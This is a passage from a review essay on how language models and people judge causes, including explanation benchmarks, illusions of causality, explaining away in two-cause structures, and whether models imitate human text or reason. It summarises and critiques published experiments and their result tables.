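| Model | Accepted real explanations | Rejected true statements that don't explain | Correlation (both statements true) | Rejected pairs with a false statement |
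|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 73% | 0.01 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 79% | 65% | 0.44 | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 76% | 0.55 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 69% | 0.55 | 90% |
| Phi-4 4B | 78% | 65% | 0.43 | 86% |
| Phi-4 14B | 78% | 78% | 0.55 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 36% | 0.32 | 47% |
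| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 | 67% |

The best models rejected about nine in ten pairs that contained a false statement. When both statements were true, they accepted between a fifth and a third of the reasons that explained nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models reject too many explanations and large ones accept too many. This is true of the Llama and Qwen2.5 families but not of the others. The smallest Qwen3 model already accepted most explanations, and the larger Phi-4 model was better than the smaller one at rejecting bad explanations. Both Gemma models in the table, despite their different sizes, accepted about 64% of the reasons that explained nothing.

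### Whether similarity misleads the models

Liu and colleagues argue that models mistake similarity of meaning for explanation. They scored each pair of statements for similarity and compared the pairs that models accepted as explanations with those they rejected. Among the pairs without a real explanation, the 169 that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, and the 546 it rightly rejected averaged 0.547. Among the real explanations, those it accepted averaged 0.593 and those it missed averaged 0.557.

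These differences are statistically reliable but small. A randomly chosen wrongly accepted pair would be more similar than a randomly chosen rightly rejected one only about 62% of the time, against 50% if similarity made no difference. Liu and colleagues also report that similarity explains about 10% of the variation in Phi-4-14B's errors. But their statistical model also included whether the reason was a real explanation, and by their own counts that factor alone accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points. They ran this analysis on data reconstructed from averages, and the counts don't match the accuracy they report for Phi-4-14B.

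Similarity is also a reasonable clue. For Qwen3-14B's pairs, similarity averaged about 0.59 for real explanations and about 0.55 for the rest, so favouring similar statements would help a model that had no other information. The evidence that similarity causes the errors is also only correlational. Similar statements may instead be harder to judge because the reason comes closer to being an explanation. A better test would reword the reason to share fewer terms with the assertion, without changing its meaning, and check whether the model's answer changed.

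CLEAR-3K measures whether models accept a statement as an explanation when it isn't one. A quarter of the questions are about mathematics, where explanations aren't causal. The sum of two angles, for example, explains the size of one of them without causing it. There are no scores from pupils, so the results don't show whether people confuse related facts with explanations less often than models do. Averaged over the largest models from four families, the correlation was lowest for biology (0.32) and highest for economics (0.58). Liu and colleagues suggest that biology is hard because many factors interact in living things, but the models might also just know less biology.

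### Same events, opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests models on questions where relying on similarity of meaning should lead to the wrong answer. The questions come in pairs about the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The other asks whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. The researchers trained models on one question from each pair and tested them on the other. A model that gives each test question the answer to the most similar training question will therefore get it wrong.

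The form of the question doesn't reveal the answer, because half of the groups have a different structure. One of these groups consists of typing practice, typing speed and "city budget week". Practice increases speed and the budget is unrelated to both, so the answers to the two forms of question are reversed.

Wang and colleagues trained one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in three ways. They tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures: a common cause of two events (as with the monsoon), a chain, and two causes of a common effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

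| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| The same, with the reasoning gradually withdrawn | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The model trained on answers alone seems to have learned very little. It got more than half of the test questions right, about as many as before training. Wang and colleagues attribute these poor results to matching on meaning, but a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get almost every test question wrong.

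The high scores are hard to interpret too. The two questions in a pair always have opposite answers, so a model that memorized each training answer and reversed it would score 100% without understanding causes. The written reasoning also describes the causal structure. For questions like the one about umbrellas, it states that no causal path leads from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third removes the association between them. A model that has learned this about the monsoon already has most of what it needs to answer the test question. Testing models on groups of events that never appeared in training would be fairer.

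The researchers also added an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9 points for the one whose reasoning was gradually removed. Irrelevant text could therefore disrupt whatever the models had learned about causes.

Like CLEAR-3K, CausalFlip tests whether models judge causal claims correctly. Neither can show whether models prefer causal language, because the question supplies the causal claim and the model only accepts or rejects it.

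### The illusion of causality in people

When two events occur together often enough, people can mistake the correlation for cause and effect. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of causality. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* gives the example of a bogus medicine for a symptom that often disappears by itself. People take the medicine, feel better and conclude that it worked.

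Researchers usually study the illusion by showing people a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered. The relevant measure is contingency, the difference that the medicine makes to the recovery rate:

ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

Here a is the number of patients who took the medicine and recovered, b the number who took it and did not recover, c the number who recovered without it, and d the number who did neither. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example:

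| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The contingency is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0, so the records give no reason to think that the pill helped. This is easier to miss when most patients take the medicine. In a task from *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, 36 of 48 patients took a substance for their headache, and 27 of them got better. Of the 12 who didn't take it, 9 got better. The contingency is again zero (27/36 − 9/12 = 0.75 − 0.75), but anyone who only counts recoveries will find three times as many among the patients who took the substance.

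People are generally good at judging a contingency when one exists. When none exists, they tend to rate it too high, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, measured this with a story about a machine that has a light and gives electric shocks. Participants saw the light on 24 times and off 8 times, and a shock followed 75% of the time in both cases. On a scale from 0 (the light has no effect) to 100 (it definitely causes shocks), 57 people gave an average rating of 56.8.

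Another 62 people saw the same events but used a scale that also ran down to −100, the rating for a light that prevents shocks. Their average rating was 39.3. Ng and colleagues point out that people avoid the ends of a scale, and that the right answer, zero, is at the end of a scale with no negative ratings. Such a scale therefore exaggerates the illusion but doesn't create it, since the average was still well above zero when negative ratings were allowed.

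Misremembering may explain part of the illusion in this experiment. Participants estimated that a shock would follow 71.5% of the time with the light on and 44.8% with it off. But in a second experiment, in which the light and the shock each occurred half the time, people learned both rates accurately and still gave positive ratings, apparently because they didn't combine the rates correctly.

### A thousand medicines that don't work

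Carro and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They paired 100 treatments with conditions and wrote ten scenarios for each pair, all with a contingency of zero. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients, showing who had received the treatment and who had recovered. The models were usually prompted to answer as a hospital doctor. Each model rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario.

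| Model | Average rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

GPT-4o mini's average is well above the 56.8 that Ng and colleagues found for people on a one-way scale, and the other two models' averages are below it. The comparison is very rough, since the stories and frequencies differed and Carro and colleagues did not test people themselves. The models also had the advantage of being shown every patient at once, whereas people saw one event at a time and had to remember each one. This is why Carro and colleagues had expected the models to do well.

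Background knowledge can't explain the overall result. Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model's training data contains good evidence that paracetamol works. But the ratings were no lower, and if anything slightly higher, for invented treatments such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn".

Carro and colleagues are too strict in counting any rating above zero as a sign of the illusion. If 40 of 100 patients recover in each group, the pill could still raise or lower the true recovery rate by up to about 14 percentage points, at the usual 95% margin of error. The uncertainty is far greater for a list of 20 patients, so a careful doctor might well give a rating of 5 or 10. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes an argument that illusory correlation, a closely related effect, is not necessarily irrational.

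The scale may also have raised the ratings. It was one-way, with "no effect" at one end, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values. The prompt also described 50 as "quite effective", while the version given to people in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* used "moderately effective". These problems make Gemini's and Claude's averages difficult to interpret, but they do little to explain GPT-4o mini's average rating for useless treatments, which was halfway between "quite" and "totally" effective.

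The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not count the patients in writing first. Carro and colleagues suggest that early successes could raise the ratings, and the one scenario they print in full begins with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered. They also didn't include any treatments that worked, so nobody can tell whether the models ignored contingency altogether or followed it but started from too high a rating, as people do.

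This experiment tests whether models infer a cause without evidence, and they erred in the same direction as people. Carro and colleagues conclude that models reproduce causal language without understanding causality, but the error alone doesn't show this, because people are also subject to the illusion, and most of them understand what it means for a medicine to work.

### Suspicious coincidences

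Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared people and newer models directly in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. In one of their stories, a surge of emails comes before a promotion decision. In another, prices go up after some business owners visit. The people and models rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. The researchers recruited 100 people and collected 100 answers from each of nine models.

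People's ratings averaged 4.34, slightly above "uncertain", and the models' ratings averaged 5.37. GPT-5.2 was among the highest at 6.24, and only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, rated the connection lower than people did. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced the difference, but their average was still about 11% higher than the human average.

Mai and colleagues then varied the evidence for four of the models:

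| Model | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous | Direct evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

In the version with evidence against a connection, the decision about the promotion came before the emails instead of after. Every model lowered its rating sharply. The models therefore do respond to evidence, but GPT-5.2 treated a suspicious coincidence almost like proof.

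The correct rating for an ambiguous story is debatable. Mentioning a surge of emails just before the decision hints that they matter, and it's reasonable for a reader to take the hint. But people read the same stories, so this alone doesn't explain why the models rated the connection higher. It could if models follow storytelling conventions more closely than people do. These results come from only two stories, so the difference may be larger or smaller in others.

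### Explaining a bad day from sensor data

In the experiments so far, models judged causal claims that researchers had supplied. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, had models write their own explanations. The researchers used three datasets on American college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience), which combine phone and activity records with mood reports. They looked for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student, and asked models what may have contributed.

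Each of the 829 cases came with three levels of evidence. The lowest covered activity, sleep and mood over three days, the middle added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the highest added context such as deadlines, location or the academic calendar. There was an open prompt, which asked for an explanation with few restrictions, and a cautious prompt, which told the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, hedge when evidence was weak and separate observations from interpretations. Three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 nano) produced a total of 14,922 explanations across these conditions.

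Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each explanation for 16 ways of claiming more than the evidence supports, answering yes or no for each. Three of these concern causes: naming a cause that the data don't support, treating a signal as a cause when it merely occurred at the same time, and inventing a mechanism that nobody observed. With the open prompt, explanations had on average 39% of these three faults for StudentLife, 30% for GLOBEM and 33% for CollegeExperience, or about one fault each. These figures combine the three faults, so the rate for co-occurring signals alone could be higher or lower. Explanations almost never got the order of events wrong.

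One StudentLife participant's mood score fell from 3 to 2 and then to 1 over three days. GPT-5 nano described the fall correctly but then offered causes, and Claude marked all three causal faults. In a GLOBEM case, the supposed problem was poor sleep, although the record showed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day. GPT-5 nano called the value unusual for that student and suggested explanations. A data error seems much more likely to explain the value than any of the student's habits.

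### More evidence and cautious prompts

More evidence did not reliably reduce faults. Across all 16 questions, the average share of faults with the open prompt stayed at 17% for StudentLife at every level of evidence. It fell from 16% to 13% for GLOBEM and from 17% to 10% for CollegeExperience, but the models differed widely. GPT-5 nano had slightly more faults with the most evidence than with the least in all three collections. Most of the improvement came from Llama, whose rate for GLOBEM fell from 12% to under 2%. A model that small may have started listing the data instead of explaining it, which would count as having no faults.

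Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra evidence can give a model more material for a story. A deadline on a student's calendar makes stress a plausible cause of a bad night, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed.

The cautious prompt worked better than the open one, though mainly for GPT-5 nano. The table shows the share of all 16 faults under each prompt, with the open prompt first.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
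|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1% → 6.6% | 5.4% → 4.2% | 9.0% → 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% → 14.8% | 15.5% → 12.7% | 13.7% → 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 21.4% → 8.0% | 20.7% → 8.0% | 20.0% → 8.2% |

The audit comes closest to an everyday why-question, but it doesn't fully separate a preference for causes from the mistake of proposing unsupported ones. Both prompts asked what may have contributed to the bad day, so any real answer had to propose causes, and the models' causal language is no evidence that they prefer it. The audit measures whether the proposed causes had support, and its standard is strict. Zhu and colleagues argue that even "may suggest stress" goes too far if nothing in the data indicates stress. A friend who heard about the same day would probably suggest stress too, and most people would not call that an error if it was clearly a guess. The researchers collected no human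 explanations for comparison.

The scoring is also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault. They don't report how often Claude agreed with them.

### When models mention the other possible causes

A model might name an unsupported cause because it can't tell a cause from a correlation, or because it can but doesn't mention the difference. Okumura (2026) tested this in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* with GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The six scenarios describe correlations in business, such as average labour costs being 15% lower at firms that have adopted AI. Those firms may differ from the rest in size or industry, so AI may not be the reason their costs are lower.

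One prompt asked the models to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice on a management decision. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or possibly reversed cause and effect. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the advice responses. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", the share rose to 73% to 100%.

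These models could evidently explain why a correlation might not be causal, but they usually left this out when giving advice. Both the academic prompt and the request to reconsider mentioned causal relationships, so the high figures reflect what models do after a strong hint. The advice is better evidence of whether they raise the problem on their own.

In one scenario, a company asked how it should judge another firm's results, and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. The wording of the request may therefore matter more than the business setting, but only one scenario asked an open question, so its subject could also explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of them blind, and those scores matched Claude's in 90%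 of cases.

Okumura believes that training models to be helpful discourages them from raising doubts when a user wants a plan. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiment didn't compare models with different training. It also didn't include people, and a consultant hired to help sell a plan to management might be just as reluctant to mention that the figures could have another cause.

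## Reasoning about two causes of one effect

In Okumura's labour-cost scenario, a firm's costs might be low because of AI or because of its industry. Someone who learns that costs are always low in that industry has less reason to credit the AI. Psychologists study this kind of reasoning with a standard task in which they describe two causes that can each produce the same effect, reveal some of the facts and ask how likely the others are.

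Researchers call two causes of one effect a collider, because the arrows from the causes meet at the effect in a causal diagram. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, illustrate it with an island where several kinds of mosquito carry Ling fever. A patient with the fever was probably bitten by an infected mosquito. If a test then shows a bite from a Reb mosquito, that bite is enough to explain the fever, so a bite from a Mar mosquito becomes less likely than it seemed before the test. Researchers call this drop in probability explaining away. Bites from the two kinds of mosquito are independent, and become related only once we know that the patient has the fever.

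### What the probabilities should be

The usual formula for a collider is the noisy-OR. Each cause has a strength m, which is the probability that it produces the effect when nothing else does. The leak, b, is the probability that the effect occurs when neither cause is present, so it covers all the causes that the story leaves out. The effect fails to occur only if every one of these fails to produce it:

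P(effect, given both causes) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

If a cause is absent, its factor drops out.

Suppose Reb and Mar are the only mosquitoes, each has a 0.5 chance of having bitten the patient, both have a strength of 0.8, and there is no leak. The probability of fever is then 0.96 after both bites, 0.8 after one and 0 after none. These four cases (one of the two bites can be either Reb's or Mar's) are equally likely to begin with. For a patient with the fever, the probability of a Reb bite is

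(0.96 + 0.8) / (0.96 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) = 0.69

Once a test shows a Mar bite, only two cases remain, a Mar bite alone or both bites, and the probability of a Reb bite falls to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) = 0.55. It stays slightly above 0.5 because two bites are a little more likely than one to cause a fever.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the causes are weaker and the fever can also come from something else.

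| Probability of | Strength 0.8, no leak | Strength 0.5, leak 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, after no bite / one bite / both | 0 / 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.65 / 0.83 |
| Reb bite, if Mar did or did not bite (nothing known about fever) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reb bite, given fever | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Reb bite, given fever and a Mar bite | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Reb bite, given fever and no Mar bite | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Reb bite, given no fever (whether or not Mar bit) | 0.17 | 0.33 |

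A common measure of explaining away is the gap between the fifth row and the fourth, which is 0.45 in the first column and 0.12 in the second. A reasoner who allows for other causes should therefore explain away much less. The second row doesn't depend on the strengths or the leak. If the causes are independent, learning about one should not change the probability of the other until something is known about the effect.

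### Two human errors

The human data come from an experiment that Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017. They taught 48 New York University undergraduates a small theory about economics, the weather or society. In one version, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes high mobility. The students then answered 11 questions of the kinds in the table by moving a slider from 0 to 100, with a diagram of the causes still on the screen.

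The theories included no figures for how common or strong the causes were, so no single rating was right or wrong. But the pattern of ratings was wrong in two ways. The students explained away only weakly, with a gap of about 0.09. They also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present and they knew nothing about the effect. Psychologists have found this second error, called a Markov violation, in more than a dozen studies.

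The students' knowledge of the world probably didn't cause the second error. They could reasonably have linked the two causes by assuming that city dwellers are less religious, but Rehder and Waldmann varied the theories, so that some students learned that high urbanization causes high mobility and others that it causes low mobility. Neither these changes nor the choice of subject made a significant difference.

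Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, defends the mutation sampler, an account in which people judge probabilities by imagining a small number of possible situations. They start from one that obviously fits the theory, with everything present or everything absent, and change one detail at a time. If they stop too soon, most of the situations they imagined are close to the starting point, so the causes seem to go together.

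If this is right, the error should vanish when no situation fits the theory. Rehder tested 112 students on a larger structure, in which one event had two effects that both affected a fourth event. When every cause made its effect more likely, the average Markov violation was 9.6 points. When one of the four links made its effect less likely, no situation fitted all the links, and the violation fell to 2.5 points, not significantly different from zero.

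Explaining away may also be weak simply because people ignore changes that are too small to matter to them. Cruz and colleagues told people how often each of two mosquitoes bit and how often its bite led to fever, then asked whether a new fact made the probability of a bite higher, lower or neither. Ruling out one bite should have raised the probability of the other by 16 points on average, and 66% of the answers were "higher". Confirming one bite should have lowered the probability of the other by only 4 points, and 35% of the answers were "lower", about what guessing would produce.

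### Four models on the same questions

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Rehder and Waldmann's questions. Each prompt contained the theory, the known facts and one question, and the model had to reply with only a number.

They summarized each set of ratings by fitting a causal Bayes net, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each part. For a collider this takes only three or four numbers: how common the causes are, how strong each one is, and how often the effect occurs for other reasons. A computer searches for the numbers that bring the net's predictions closest to the ratings. A good fit means the ratings are consistent with one set of beliefs about the causes, whether or not those beliefs are true.

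The last column of the table is worked out from the average fitted numbers, so it is only approximate.

| | Correlation with people | Explained away | Treated the causes as | Correlation with the fitted net | Chance of the effect with neither cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | Weakly | Linked | 0.78 | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | More than people | Nearly independent | 0.89 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Most strongly | Slightly opposed | 0.88 | 2% |
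| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | No | More linked than people did | 0.73 | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | No | More linked than people did | 0.67 | 32% |

GPT-4o and Claude were more consistent than the average student and came closer to the normative answers. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro exaggerated the errors that people make. Even when the effect was already known, both rated one cause as more likely when told that the other was present, which is the reverse of explaining away. The mutation sampler also described these two models' ratings much better than a plain causal net did.

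The models relied on background knowledge of the subject more than the students did. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every model, although the theory gave no reason to think one cause was stronger.

The slider started at 50, which may have made the students look more cautious than they were. Their highest and lowest average ratings were 66 points apart, compared with 100 for GPT-4o. But stretching the students' ratings to the full scale would raise their explaining away only from 0.09 to about 0.14.

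### More than 20 models

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) repeated the comparison in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* with more than 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the noisy-OR for their causal nets. Besides the explaining-away gap and the size of the Markov violation, they measured background-adjusted causal strength, which is the average strength of the two causes minus the leak. It is 1 for an agent that thinks the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. It would be 0.8 and 0.2 for the two columns of the mosquito table.

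Most of the models explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent. A workshop abstract about the project, Dettki's *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), reports that 27 of 30 models explained away at least a little and 24 did so more than people. Eight models had Markov violations when they answered without reasoning first. Some of the 30 seem to be the same GPT-5 model at different settings.

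Most models also scored above people on background-adjusted strength, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1. The models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had leaks of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. Their answers treated the two causes named in the theory as nearly always working, and almost nothing else as producing the effect. A few models scored below people. Their answers treated the named causes as weak and the effect as likely to occur without them.

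The best models' ratings still had a correlation of about 0.85 with people's. The correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, and much of that order follows from simple facts, such as an effect being more likely when its causes are present. A model can therefore get much of the order right without making either human error. No model got much above 0.85, perhaps because the errors make people's order slightly different from the models'.

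A small net described most models' answers well. The researchers tested this by fitting the net to ten of the questions and using it to predict the eleventh. The median R² was 0.93 for models answering directly, about the same as for people (0.94), and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99. The human figure probably overstates how well the net predicts individual people, since it seems to come from ratings pooled across the students.

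### Nonsense words and stray sentences

A model might do well on a question about interest rates because its training data contains a lot about them. Dettki and colleagues therefore wrote versions in which random ten-character strings replaced the names of the causes and the effect. In such a prompt, high u8jzPde0Ig might cause weak epfJBd0Kh8. They also added irrelevant text to some prompts, either meaningless Latin filler or sentences from one of the other stories. They asked for each rating with and without chain-of-thought, which makes eight conditions.

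Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of ratings in all eight, but many other models were less consistent. Irrelevant text reduced explaining away and made Markov violations more common, though they were still less common than among people. The causal nets fitted worst when the text was abstract and also contained irrelevant material.

Chain-of-thought reasoning usually undid the damage. It helped weak models most. With the original stories, it raised the correlation between people's answers and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, from about 0.34 to 0.85. Models that already reasoned well gained little, and a few got slightly worse. GPT-4o and o3-mini, for example, explained away a little less with it.

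No people answered the abstract or cluttered versions, so it is unclear whether the weaker models were unusually easy to distract or whether students would have done even worse with names like u8jzPde0Ig.

### Evidence against copying human judgments

Most of the models were not simply reproducing human judgments. A model that rated causes by predicting a typical person's answers should also make that person's errors, which are regular enough for psychologists to predict when they will appear and disappear. Most of the models did not make these errors. Memorized facts about the economy can't fully explain the ratings either, since the better models gave much the same pattern for random strings.

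The errors that some models did make are not good evidence for copying. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro linked the causes more strongly than people do. A system that only tracks which things occur in the same passage would do this without learning anything about human judgment.

The argument also has a gap, because a model may have learned the rule for explaining away from probability textbooks, where it is standard material. People seldom write down how likely one cause is given another, so the training text may have contained few such judgments, but it certainly contained explanations of the correct method. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues more generally that scientific writing is full of statements about what happens when someone intervenes in a system, and that models absorb causal knowledge from them. Applying a textbook rule to new words is still different from repeating a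 human rating, but it may not require much understanding of causes.

A case where the textbook rule fails would be a better test. Cruz and colleagues describe one in which Reb and Mar mosquitoes rarely bite, but almost always bite together when they do. Finding a Reb bite then makes a Mar bite more likely, even in a patient known to have the fever. A model that had only memorized the rule would rate a Mar bite less likely.

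A model that knows the rules may still fail to follow the evidence. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models data on a drink's health effects and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was good for people and "UltraSugar" was bad for them, regardless of what the data showed.

### Causes outside the story

Some apparent human errors may be reasonable. Social mobility has many causes besides urbanization and religion, and the students may have considered these even though the theory didn't mention them. The prompts didn't tell people or models whether to ignore such causes. Dettki accepts that a low leak isn't always best, and that some tasks call for uncertainty about unobserved causes.

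We can roughly estimate how much this explains from the numbers fitted to the students' ratings in the four-model study. In that fit, the effect has a 23% chance of occurring when neither cause is present. A consistent reasoner with the fitted beliefs would have an explaining-away gap of about 0.18, compared with 0.45 in the mosquito example. The students' gap was 0.09, so even after allowing for other causes, they explained away about half as much as they should have.

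Unmentioned causes of the effect can't justify the Markov violations, because such causes don't affect whether the two mentioned causes are independent. An unmentioned cause of both could justify the violations, since it could make the two tend to occur together. The wording in the printed example of the abstract prompt, that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect, describes how they act and doesn't rule out such a link between them.

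People may also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Cruz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the researchers thought some participants followed the noisy-OR while others merely associated the events with one another. Such a mixture would produce weak explaining away on average, even if few individuals explained away weakly. Comparing each model with individual students would show whether the stricter models resemble some of the students.

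### From ratings to explanations

The ratings in these experiments show what a model believes about which causes were present, but the experiments did not ask why mobility was high. An explainer needs such beliefs before choosing which causes to mention. If a doctor has found a Reb bite, a model that fails to explain away will be too likely to include a Mar bite in its explanation of the fever. If the doctor rules out a Mar bite, a model that leaves no room for causes other than the two bites will attribute the fever to a Reb bite with complete confidence, when 0.68 might be closer to the truth.

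We can't tell from the ratings how many causes a model would name in an explanation. People explain away only weakly, so they still think the second cause may well have been present, yet their explanations usually mention only one or two causes. Their selectivity must therefore come largely from something other than explaining away. In the pen story, for instance, everyone knows that the assistant took a pen too. A model that explains away strongly could still list every possible cause of the fever. The questions also had no foil, so we can't use them to judge whether models' explanations are contrastive.

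The chain-of-thought versions come closest to explanations, because the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a number. Dettki suggests studying these texts to find out whether models consider unmentioned causes and how they deal with them.

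## Imitation of human text or causal reasoning

Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested were not copying human judgments about which causes were present. But those models gave ratings, not explanations. A model could work out which causes were present and still choose which one to mention by following patterns learned in training.

There are two competing hypotheses about how a model chooses which cause to name. The imitation hypothesis is that it names a cause because people who wrote about similar events tended to name it. The reasoning hypothesis is that it works out what depended on what in the case at hand and names a cause on that basis.

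### Where the predictions differ

Whether a model imitates human text or reasons about causes, it will usually explain a familiar event the same way. It will blame the seals for the Challenger explosion in either case, because the seals failed and because accounts of the explosion mention them. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers have to change the wording and the causal structure separately.

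| Change to the question | If the model imitates | If the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words replace familiar ones | Worse answers | Nearly the same answers |
| The causal structure changes, but hardly any of the wording | The same cause as before | A different cause, if the change matters |
| The wording changes, but not the causal structure | Possibly a different cause | The same cause as before |

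*Better Think Thrice* (2026) sets a similar standard for questions with a changed premise. A model must detect the change and infer what follows from it. A model that does both has internalized the causal structure, as far as its behaviour shows.

If language models imitate human text, their explanations should also show human-like phrasing and human biases, but these are weaker evidence of imitation. A system that reasoned in the limited way people do would share their biases, and a perfect reasoner could still write ordinary English.

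Reasoning about causes also can't supply everything a human-like explanation needs. In the pen story, the shortage depended equally on the professor and the assistant. Icard and colleagues argue that people prefer to cite the professor because of the alternatives they tend to imagine, but a machine has no particular reason to consider the same ones. It has to learn from people that a broken rule is worth mentioning. Contrast is different because, once the foil is fixed, the facts of the case determine what made the difference.

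### Parrots and their critics

Kunz and Kuhlmann introduce imitation as a hypothesis, but in their conclusion they state as fact that models imitate the human explanations in their training text. Their study can't establish this, because they had no access to GPT-4's training data and couldn't compare its explanations with the text it supposedly imitated. A model that reasoned about causes and then kept its answer short would also give selective explanations.

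Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, gave the imitation hypothesis its best-known form. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the answer and repeating it was the best way to reduce prediction errors. The model would then have learned a correlation between the question and an answer that happens to be about causes. For example, a scientist can infer from measurements that temperature falls with altitude, while a model can learn the fact from an encyclopedia.

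The paper's own tests support this idea less than its title suggests. In one set of 15 questions, a model was told that one thing causes another, which causes a third, and had to say what followed. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used only invented words, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Its two mistakes were on questions that included familiar phrases, such as rising temperatures and melting poles. If the model were imitating text, it should have done better on the familiar phrases than on the invented words.

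After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 got all 15 right. Zečević and colleagues reasonably object that worked examples give the model a line of thought to copy, but GPT-4 had solved the six invented cases without any. Six yes-or-no questions are a small sample, though, and the older models in the study did much worse.

Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favourable view in a 2023 paper subtitled "Opening a new frontier for causality". They found that models did well on the Tübingen pairs, a test that asks which variable affects the other in each of 108 pairs. Zečević and colleagues reply that the models received only the variables' names, not measurements, so they could have recalled the answers. They add that some pairs make a poor test, such as the one that pairs the week of a measurement with the protein in a cow's milk.

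The two positions are compatible. High accuracy on such pairs means that a model has stored causal knowledge, which any explainer needs, but it doesn't show whether the model can find the cause of an event that nobody has written about.

### Whether learning from text rules out reasoning

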